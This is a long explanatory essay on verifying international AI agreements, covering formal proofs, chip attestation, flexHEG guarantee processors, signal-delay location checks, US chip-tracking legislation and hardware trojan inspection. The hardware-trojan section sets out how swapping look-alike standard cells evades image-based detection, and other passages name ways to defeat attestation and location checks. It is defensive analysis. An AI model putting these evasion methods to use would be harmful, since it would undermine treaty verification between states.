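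Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and they list much of what they would need as unsolved problems, including a practical formalism for compliant hardware, sensors with provable accuracy, and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible kind of tampering. Even if a device erases its secret keys when it senses an intruder, an attacker can disable it by triggering the erasure.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

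A larger group that includes both of them made a more careful proposal the following year. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with the same main parts as Dalrymple's 2022 scheme: a mathematical *world model*, a safety specification, and a program that checks an AI system against both. The program issues a certificate that others can audit.

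They cite bridges as a case where theory improved safety. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

A certificate can put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out entirely, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the model of a sealed meter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about the physical device in any given hour, the guarantee falls to about 42 per cent over a year (8,760 hours), even if the proof about the meter's software is flawless.

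Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). The meter's specification belongs at level 3 because it is a hand-written rule for a limited property. They treat higher levels as safer, but rival states may prefer a level 3 rule because their officials could read it.

Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. His best example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that its software would not fail because of bugs, but they had no such guarantee against a defective transistor, let alone for the landing as a whole. Mars missions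 have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

Dickson is most persuasive on the most ambitious proposals, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything harmful. In his view, predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. He expects AI to help find proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements they depend on.

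Some replies concern what the 2024 paper promised. Martinez Suñe objects that its proposal requires a measurable bound on risk and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's essay accuses him of attacking a straw man and quotes narrower examples of what proof might cover, including AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), covers the physics in more detail. She argues that a model can be useful without being exact, provided it errs in a known direction. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*. Engineers can rely on a temperature staying below 50 degrees without knowing its exact value. Likewise, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. This test would also rule out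 some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

The same method could partly solve the meter's problem with false declarations. The meter could ignore the declared figure and record every job as if the chips had run at full speed throughout. The real work could then never exceed the recorded work, but an honest operator would use up its allowance much sooner. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, an allowance of 10²⁵ operations would run out in about 12 days, although the chips would need a month to do that much work. The meter would also depend on an accurate clock and on a correct figure for the chips' top speed, which is higher when they calculate with less precise numbers. These are physical assumptions of the kind Dickson worries about, but engineers can test a clock and measure a chip's top speed much more easily than they can predict the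 course of a disease.

One commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and adds that Ammann's plan to monitor systems in operation would be pointless if the guarantees were real. The second objection seems wrong, because a guarantee depends on its description of the world, and it makes sense to keep watching for signs that the description is no longer true. Useful overapproximations probably exist in some cases but not others. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, and she does not recommend it for chatbots.

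Dickson's last objection applies fully to verification tools. Even if the proof is valid, people still need to know that the machine in front of them is the one it describes. He expects that checking this would require continual physical inspection, with access to designs and source code that companies would not want to give. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular machine, but concedes that people then have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

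Proof is more reliable for the software inside a device, even when the device is in use and under attack. Ammann recounts that in HACMS, an American military research programme, software components with machine-checked proofs withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Critics largely accept this narrower use. Dickson recommends further work on tools that prove programs free of bugs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours having AI develop formally verified tools and software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

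### How much proving AI can do

Human labour used to limit how much software could be proved correct. One of the HACMS components, the small operating system core seL4, has about 8,700 lines of code, and its original proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the effort of building the proof tools. At that rate, a network tap with 2,000 lines of software would need between four and five person-years. A government could easily do this for one tap, but not for every device in a verification system and every later change to those devices. According to Ammann, the effort has also tended to grow faster than the size of the software.

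Hardware designers have used automatic proof for longer. Tegmark and Omohundro write that by 2000 these designers routinely ran such tools on chip designs. Designers apply proof mostly to smaller parts of a chip, such as its arithmetic circuits, and test the whole chip with many random inputs.

AI systems made their early progress on mathematics that people had already worked out. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in Metamath's library, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent. Ammann reported in her 2025 reply that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in formal language, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

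In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten open research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so a person still had to read and judge them, as with Kempe's map proof in 1879. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the proofs' correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

The company's August release also included machine-checked proofs. An early version of its Astra model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a widely used formal language with its own proof checker. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript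 ran to 249 pages and that the public Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step the author has left unproved. Anyone who doubts a result can run the checker. They still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem and that the proof adds no axioms of its own, but this is far less work than refereeing 249 pages.

Finding the solutions was cheap. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000 for all ten (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem, which would still total less than $20,000. Neither figure includes the translation into Lean. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The number of failures matters for judging the model's mathematical ability, but it matters less to someone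 who needs a proof about a meter, because the checker rejects failed attempts and they only add to the cost.

In October 2026 OpenAI released further manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. For the rest, readers are back to relying on experts.

These results are strong evidence that AI can find difficult proofs and write them in a form that a machine can check. They are weaker evidence about devices, because the difficulty there is different. A famous open problem has a short statement that experts agreed on years ago, and its proof needs a new idea. A proof about a network tap might need no new ideas, but it would have to cover thousands of routine cases, and its statement might be the most contested part of the work. AI systems can certainly produce work in that volume. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program that would have taken a human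 engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. But that program came without proofs, and quickly written software is of little use to a suspicious state unless the proofs can be written as quickly.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to close this gap. It has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The £18 million once set aside for specialised models now funds tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple as director.

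In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections across the open internet, such as the ones power grids and air traffic control now rely on. A firewall is similar to a network tap in that both sit on a data link and the people who depend on them need to know exactly what can get through.

A funding call that Ammann's programme opened in September 2026 comes close to testing whether AI can build such components. Teams must produce security-critical software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They must state which attacks and assumptions the proofs cover, and use AI to prove things they could not otherwise prove. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. ARIA plans to tell the first applicants by 30 November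 2026 whether they have funding. The call covers only software. A meter or a tap would also need proofs that tie its program to the electronics it runs on. The programme hopes to take on such proofs, among other harder problems, as its tools improve.

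## Monitors and attestation built into AI chips

The proof about the compute meter left open how to get a true figure for the work each job does, and how the inspecting party can know that the other side's chips are really running the meter's program. Monitors and attestation built into the chips could help with both. Some AI chips on the market already have limited versions of these features, because cloud customers wanted evidence about the machines they rent.

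### A signed reply from a chip

Suppose two states have approved a monitoring program, and the inspecting party wants to know whether a particular chip in the other side's data centre is running it. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key, which is a very large number, into the chip and vouches for a matching public key that anyone may see. Nvidia fuses such keys into its H100 chips, as Ansari describes.
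2. When the chip starts, a small piece of permanent code reads the software that is about to run and computes its *digest*. This is a number of fixed length that will almost certainly be different if anyone has changed even one bit of the software. Engineers call this step measurement.
3. The inspecting party sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip combines the digest with the challenge and signs the result with its secret key.
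5. The inspecting party checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the reply contains the new challenge, and compares the digest with that of the approved program.

Without the challenge, the inspected party could record a good reply on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's reply again.

The signature is hard to forge because factoring a large number is much harder than multiplying its factors together. In a small example, the public key consists of 1,022,117, which is the product of 1,009 and 1,013, and the exponent 5. Anyone who knows the two factors can work out the matching secret exponent, 816,077. If the digest and challenge combine to give 888,312, the chip raises that number to the power of 816,077 and divides by 1,022,117. The remainder, 123, is the signature. The inspecting party raises 123 to the fifth power, which gives 28,153,056,843, and divides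 by 1,022,117. The remainder is 888,312, so the signature is valid. Numbers this small are easy to factor, so real keys of this type have hundreds of digits. Many chips use a different kind of mathematics that is also easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a device holding the secret key started with the approved software and answered after the challenge was sent. This helps detect crude fraud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not sign a challenge. The paper suggests checking serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation from a chip that is switched on.

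The reply reveals much less about what the owner does with the program. Training software has the same digest whether it runs for an hour or a year, so the inspecting party needs a record of what happened after start-up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on such records. Keys in the server's main processor and in the AI chip sign a list of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the complete logs can confirm what ran but also sees the other side's secrets, so a treaty would need an automatic check that releases only a signed certificate that the job passed.

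Even a complete record of a computation would not always reveal its purpose. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and concede that a monitor on the chip can enforce a distinction only if the distinction makes a technical difference to the computation.

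A chip's reply to an attestation challenge is no evidence about any other chip. Every declared chip could give perfect replies while undeclared ones train a model elsewhere, so attestation needs a nearly complete list of chips. Within the declared data centre, the owner can also restart a chip with different software after it has replied, so the inspecting party has to keep sending challenges.

Inspectors must also trust the manufacturer. A dishonest one could certify a key held in an ordinary computer, which could then sign any digest. Chinese inspectors examining an American data centre would therefore have to trust an American chip company. An attacker who extracts the key from a genuine chip can also sign any digest, so the factory and the chip's physical protection matter as much as the cryptography. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and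 a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal for treaty use is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues, including Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, set out in a series of reports for ARIA. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which would monitor the AI chip's work and sign statements about it. The guarantee processor's design would be public, and simple enough to be much easier to examine than an AI chip's. Publishing it would not reveal the AI chip maker's trade secrets.

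The compute meter could be one of the programs on the guarantee processor. The processor would measure each job itself, so the owner could no longer understate how much computation it used. Processors on different chips could exchange signed counts and add them up, and the inspecting party would learn only that a model took less than the agreed amount of computation.

The guarantee processor needs reliable measurements of the AI chip's work. H100s already have counters that track operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and a rigged chip could report false counts. Petrie and Aarne prefer an *interlock*, in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor can then hold back data if a job breaks the rules, and it can repeat small samples of the work to check whether the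 AI chip is reporting it accurately. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power to keep up with one of them.

They think the network card would be a good place for the interlock. Traffic between servers already goes through it, and data centre owners can replace it without the AI chip maker's help. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems.

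The enclosure is meant to keep an owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the enclosure erases the secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses. The response needed depends on what the states have promised. For statements about past work, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering leaves visible traces, since inspectors would discover it later. But a state that promises not to run large training jobs for the next five years could break the enclosures and run them anyway, so that promise is credible only if breaking the enclosures destroys the chips.

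None of this exists as a finished product. The 2025 reports describe a prototype that measures power use. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Building the processor into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones, or up to about eight years in all.

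### Who may change the rules

AI methods change quickly, so a rule fixed in hardware would soon be out of date. The guarantee processor would therefore accept new rules, but only if enough parties named in advance signed them. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

The number of signatures required determines who has power over whom. With five states, the arithmetic is simple:

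| Signatures required | Who can impose a change | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one state |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |

Blocking an update may be harmful. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they install an update about every three months, to keep security fixes current. If all five states had to sign each update, one state could shut down every chip in the system, including its own, by refusing to sign for three months. If three signatures were enough, three states could approve a rule that shut down only the other two states' chips.

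Updates could also change the rules for accepting later updates. Three states out of five could use this to permanently remove the other two from the list of signatories. Petrie and Aarne allow for different kinds of update to need different approvals, which suggests a partial solution. A security fix could need only a few signatures, while new restrictions and changes to the list of signatories would need every signature. Somebody would then have the additional job of checking, every few months, that an update labelled as a security fix contained nothing else. States could also agree on uses that no later update may forbid, an option that Petrie and colleagues list.

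A separate choice is whether the chips should block violations or only report them. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an agreement has to prevent violations, because penalties are useless after a catastrophe. Petrie and colleagues would also accept a version that only reports, and note that this would give states no new power to coerce each other. The reporting version seems much easier for a rival to accept. One reader of Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's article asked whether Xi would accept their solution, and Ansari expects many states to refuse any system that lets outsiders switch off their chips. Ansari also notes that nobody has built a prototype in which several governments jointly authorise training runs.

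Joint control would also bind states unequally, even with unanimous voting. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states able to make advanced chips could leave the arrangement gradually by making chips without guarantee processors. States that buy all their chips would not have this option.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Estimating a chip's location takes much less new hardware. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close.

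Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request over fibre, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. A cheater might have a faster connection, such as a radio link, so the safe limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km.

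Suppose a company is allowed to use its chips in Malaysia but not in China, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a round trip takes more than 17 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur behind a busy network. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The server can remove most accidental delay by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply. An honest owner has every reason to reply quickly. If an owner can't produce a quick reply, they have not proved that the chip is where it should be, and the inspecting party can ask for a visit.

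Avellar and Grunewald seem to contradict the "never nearer" rule when they warn that cheaters could use private fibre and fast links to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds. If replies from 500 km away normally take 10 milliseconds because of detours and equipment along the route, a chip with a direct cable could reply just as quickly from 1,000 km, but not from 2,600 km. The speed-of-light limit fails only if one of its assumptions is false, for example if the cheater controls the landmark server or has copied the chip's key to a computer near that server. Avellar and Grunewald mention captured servers as a danger, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

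The method can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because chips must be running and connected to reply. It is cheap compared with the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives less than $1 million over several years. Engineers have already tried a rudimentary version on H100s.

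### US legislation and Nvidia's tracking tool

Location checks are closer to becoming law than anything else in this field, though the aim is to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, not to verify international agreements. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

Accounts of what the bill requires differ. A congressional press release, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, lists mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the committee's version does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports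 the second reading. It would give the Commerce Department a year from the law taking effect to require some "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could use signal delay, but periodic on-site audits would also be allowed. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. That seems to be a real problem unless Commerce requires audits at short notice.

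The industry's position on feasibility is also unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

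The bill would help find chips but would not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which every advanced chip would have to confirm that it has a licence before connecting. That would bring American law much closer to the enforcing kind of flexHEG, with one government in control.

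The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of smuggling. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress had not yet passed them. One advocate of AI regulation estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

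On 30 November, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that some AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. So it mainly helps honest customers show that they still have their chips.

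An agreement between rivals would need more than this, because American export law lets the United States ask where its chips have gone but gives China no way to ask what American data centres are doing. Still, working with the software and landmark servers would provide useful experience, and Avellar and Grunewald see export controls partly as a chance to test tools for later agreements.

### What AI has contributed to chip design

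People designed the flexHEG proposal and the location schemes above, and no AI-designed verification device appears to have been published. The evidence that AI could design one comes from its use in designing ordinary chips.

The best-known early case is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the large blocks of a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power use, speed and area. Google used such layouts in its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and disputed its advantage in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), finding that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips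 and used far less computing power.

This dispute is about whether the layouts were better, which matters more for Google's costs than for a treaty. Standard software can compare a layout with its circuit diagram, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI drew the layout.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. For example, a multiplier for two 4-bit numbers doesn't need a ninth output bit, because the largest possible product, 15 × 15 = 225, fits in 8 bits. An engineer can check this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 64-bit inputs can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, which is too many to try, so for larger circuits engineers use programs that prove the old and new versions equivalent.

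Google's TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's circuit was correct. The achievement was modest, though, and DeepMind acknowledged that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

In 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed a complete simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The agent produced everything down to the layout and tested the design in simulation. The layout used manufacturing rules meant for research, which no factory follows exactly, so the design was still some way from a working chip.

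Checkers could compare the AlphaEvolve and Verkor designs with reliable references. AlphaEvolve's circuit had to match the old one. Verkor's processor had to follow RISC-V, a public standard for what each instruction does, and engineers already have trusted simulators for it. A guarantee processor has no such reference for its most important job. Two states would first have to agree on what counts as a training run and which data the processor may release.

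AI could probably do much of the rest. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for small security processors, and Petrie and colleagues suggest extending them into a guarantee processor. An AI could propose simpler circuits, write tests and supply proofs about the monitor's logic. Petrie and colleagues also propose that AI systems develop the software that checks complicated claims about a chip's work, and that other AIs use at least as much computing power to look for flaws in it as was used to develop it.

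Faster design would shorten only part of the wait. Adding a guarantee processor to new chips would take one to four years. Even if AI cut that to almost nothing, replacing the old chips would still take about three or four years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. AI design help would therefore make the most difference for devices that engineers can add to chips already in use, such as a modified network card.

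## Knowing that the chip made is the chip designed

Suppose two states have agreed on a design for a guarantee processor, the small monitoring chip in the flexHEG proposal. Engineers on both sides have read the specification, and both states' proof checkers have accepted the proofs. A factory makes 10,000 of the processors, and the inspected party installs them next to its AI chips. All of this evidence is about the design file, and somebody may have changed the chips during manufacture, shipping or installation.

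### From design file to rack

A finished chip design is a layout file, a drawing of every transistor and wire. Most design firms have no factory, so they send the file to a *foundry*, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry turns the layout into *masks*, plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and prints the layers one after another onto a *wafer*, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. The wafer is then cut into individual chips, and each goes into a protective package.

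| Stage | Who could change the chip | Evidence a rival state could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | The designer, or an intruder who alters the file on its way to the foundry | A digest of the agreed file to compare with the foundry's copy |
| Masks | Foundry staff who handle the masks or their data | Inspection of the masks, and a count of how many exist |
| Wafer | Engineers who change a step in the process | Supervised production, and microscope images of sample chips |
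| Package | The packaging firm, by adding or exchanging a chip | X-ray images and opened samples |
| Shipment | Carriers, or an intelligence agency that intercepts the crate | Seals, serial numbers and a signed reply from the chip |
| Rack | The owner and its technicians | Seals, cameras and repeat visits |

Good evidence from a late stage does not make up for missing evidence from an early one. A crate can arrive with its seals intact and still contain chips that the foundry altered. Those chips would also pass an attestation challenge, because they hold genuine keys.

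### Hardware trojans

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It might leak a secret key, switch off a security check or make the chip fail on command, and no software update can remove it.

Planting a hardware trojan may take only one person. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) considers an attacker who changes only a few *standard cells*, the ready-made blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. Each cell performs a simple logical operation. A foundry employee with access to the design files, or a hacker who broke into the foundry's file storage, could swap some cells for others from the same catalogue. The foundry would then make the altered chip as usual.

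Ordinary testing can miss a trojan that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. If the signal is a 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend such tests, and measurements of power use, because they are cheap and catch cruder changes.

A foundry can also reduce its risk of being caught by altering only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attacker who uses a separate mask for a small part of a batch, so that examiners who take a few chips apart will probably see only unaltered ones.

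### Comparing a chip with its layout

To examine a chip closely, a laboratory removes the package, strips away layers and photographs what is underneath with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of pictures and compares them with the layout. The process destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave it intact, but has so far required a particle accelerator to reach the necessary resolution.

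In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried the method on four real chips from the generations labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). They could not plant trojans in finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

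Dorschel and colleagues later reanalyzed the same images using a new method. It compares the positions of a cell's *vias*, small vertical connectors that appear as bright dots, with their usual positions in that type of cell. The table covers the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another.

| Chip | Puschner and colleagues: missed | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: missed | False alarms |
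|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 136 | 0 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 11 | 0 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 0 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 changes, although on the 65 nm chip it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. But the test was small, and a method that misses 12 per cent of changes would still find all 24 about one time in 20.

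A real attacker would also choose the changes more carefully. When Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of equally wide cells with different functions, they found some pairs with vias in exactly the same places: five on the 28 nm chip and one each on the 90 and 40 nm chips. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite things. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. If an attacker replaces one cell in such a pair with the other, the method can't detect the change. The researchers showed, in a 28 nm layout that was never manufactured, that two such swaps were enough to disable the check that keeps ordinary programs out of a small processor's protected memory.

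A designer can defend against this by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the five pairs at 28 nm. In the researchers' test, doing so increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. States that ask an AI for a chip design could require this precaution in the specification, so that the chip has to be easy to inspect as well as correct.

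### What AI adds to the examination

Examiners also need to trace the metal wires that connect a chip's cells, and these wires look different on every chip. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general image model from Meta to this job, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. The paper counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as a broken wire or a false connection between two wires.

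| Images tested | SAMSEM | Best earlier method they could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the seven chips used in training | 0.72% | 4.44% |
| Seven chips the model had never seen | 5.53% | 22.25% |

Training on all 14 chips reduced the error rate to 0.62 per cent. This lower rate is probably the relevant one for a treaty, because the states would know the chip in advance and could train the model on it. But if the rate is errors per wire, a chip with a million wires would still produce about 6,200 false differences. Somebody would have to recheck each one or accept that a trojan might be among them. Preparing and photographing a chip can also take weeks to months, which is longer than the software takes.

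These results come from chips much older than the ones in an AI data centre. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on working out a circuit from finished hardware. The papers on chips mostly cover the generations from 180 to 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four papers cover the type of transistor that followed around 2012, and none cover the newest type. The reviewers could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers. Government laboratories may be further ahead, since they do much of the practical work in this field and publish little of it.

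Even if a chip matches its layout perfectly, the layout itself may be suspect if a rival designed it. Baker and colleagues suggest recovering the circuit from the images and comparing it with the claimed one. Alternatively, the inspecting party could rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. However, the software does not always give the same result twice, and one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

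Baker and colleagues mention two further tricks. An approved security block could be a decoy that is not properly connected to the rest of the chip. A designer could also understate the chip's top speed, so that a compute meter relying on that figure would undercount.

### How many chips to destroy

Since the examination destroys chips, a state can only examine a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the chips contain a trojan and inspectors examine *n* chips chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

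1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a small share p of the chips is altered, inspectors need to examine roughly 3/p chips for the same chance, so they would need about 3,000 if one chip in a thousand contained a trojan.

The formula assumes a very large supply. If only ten of the 10,000 guarantee processors are altered, inspectors need to destroy about 2,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If a single processor is altered, they need to destroy 9,500.

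How much a few altered chips matter depends on what one of them can do. One rigged meter among 10,000 hides very little computing, but sampling gives almost no protection against a single network tap that leaks a model's weights.

The inspecting party itself has to choose the sample from all the chips, and nobody may swap any chips afterwards. If all 300 came from a few wafers, the inspection could miss a trojan that a separate mask had put only on other wafers.

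Above all, the formula assumes that examiners always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise one with probability *d*, the chance of detecting the alteration becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. With *d* at one half, examining 300 chips gives a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. If the attacker used cells with identical vias and the examiners look only at vias, *d* is zero, and the examiners could destroy all 10,000 chips without finding anything.

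This also limits one way of speeding up the work. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. They acknowledge that this uses more chips, but it also weakens the sample, because the examiners see only one layer of each copy. If the trojan is visible in only one of 100 layers, *d* falls to 1 per cent, and examining 300 chips gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Scanning only a known security component, which they also suggest, seems better, as does photographing only the lowest layers, where exchanged cells show up.

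### Supervision and seals

States could also watch the chips being made, which Baker and colleagues list as an alternative or an addition to scanning. Supervisors could compare the foundry's file with the agreed one, count the masks and lock them up between uses. This would make it harder to alter part of a batch with a separate mask. Supervision would probably not expose an engineer who slightly changed the chemistry of one step, and it would reveal the foundry's secret manufacturing methods to the supervisors. Location is also a problem because China would be unlikely to regard TSMC's factories in Taiwan as neutral ground.

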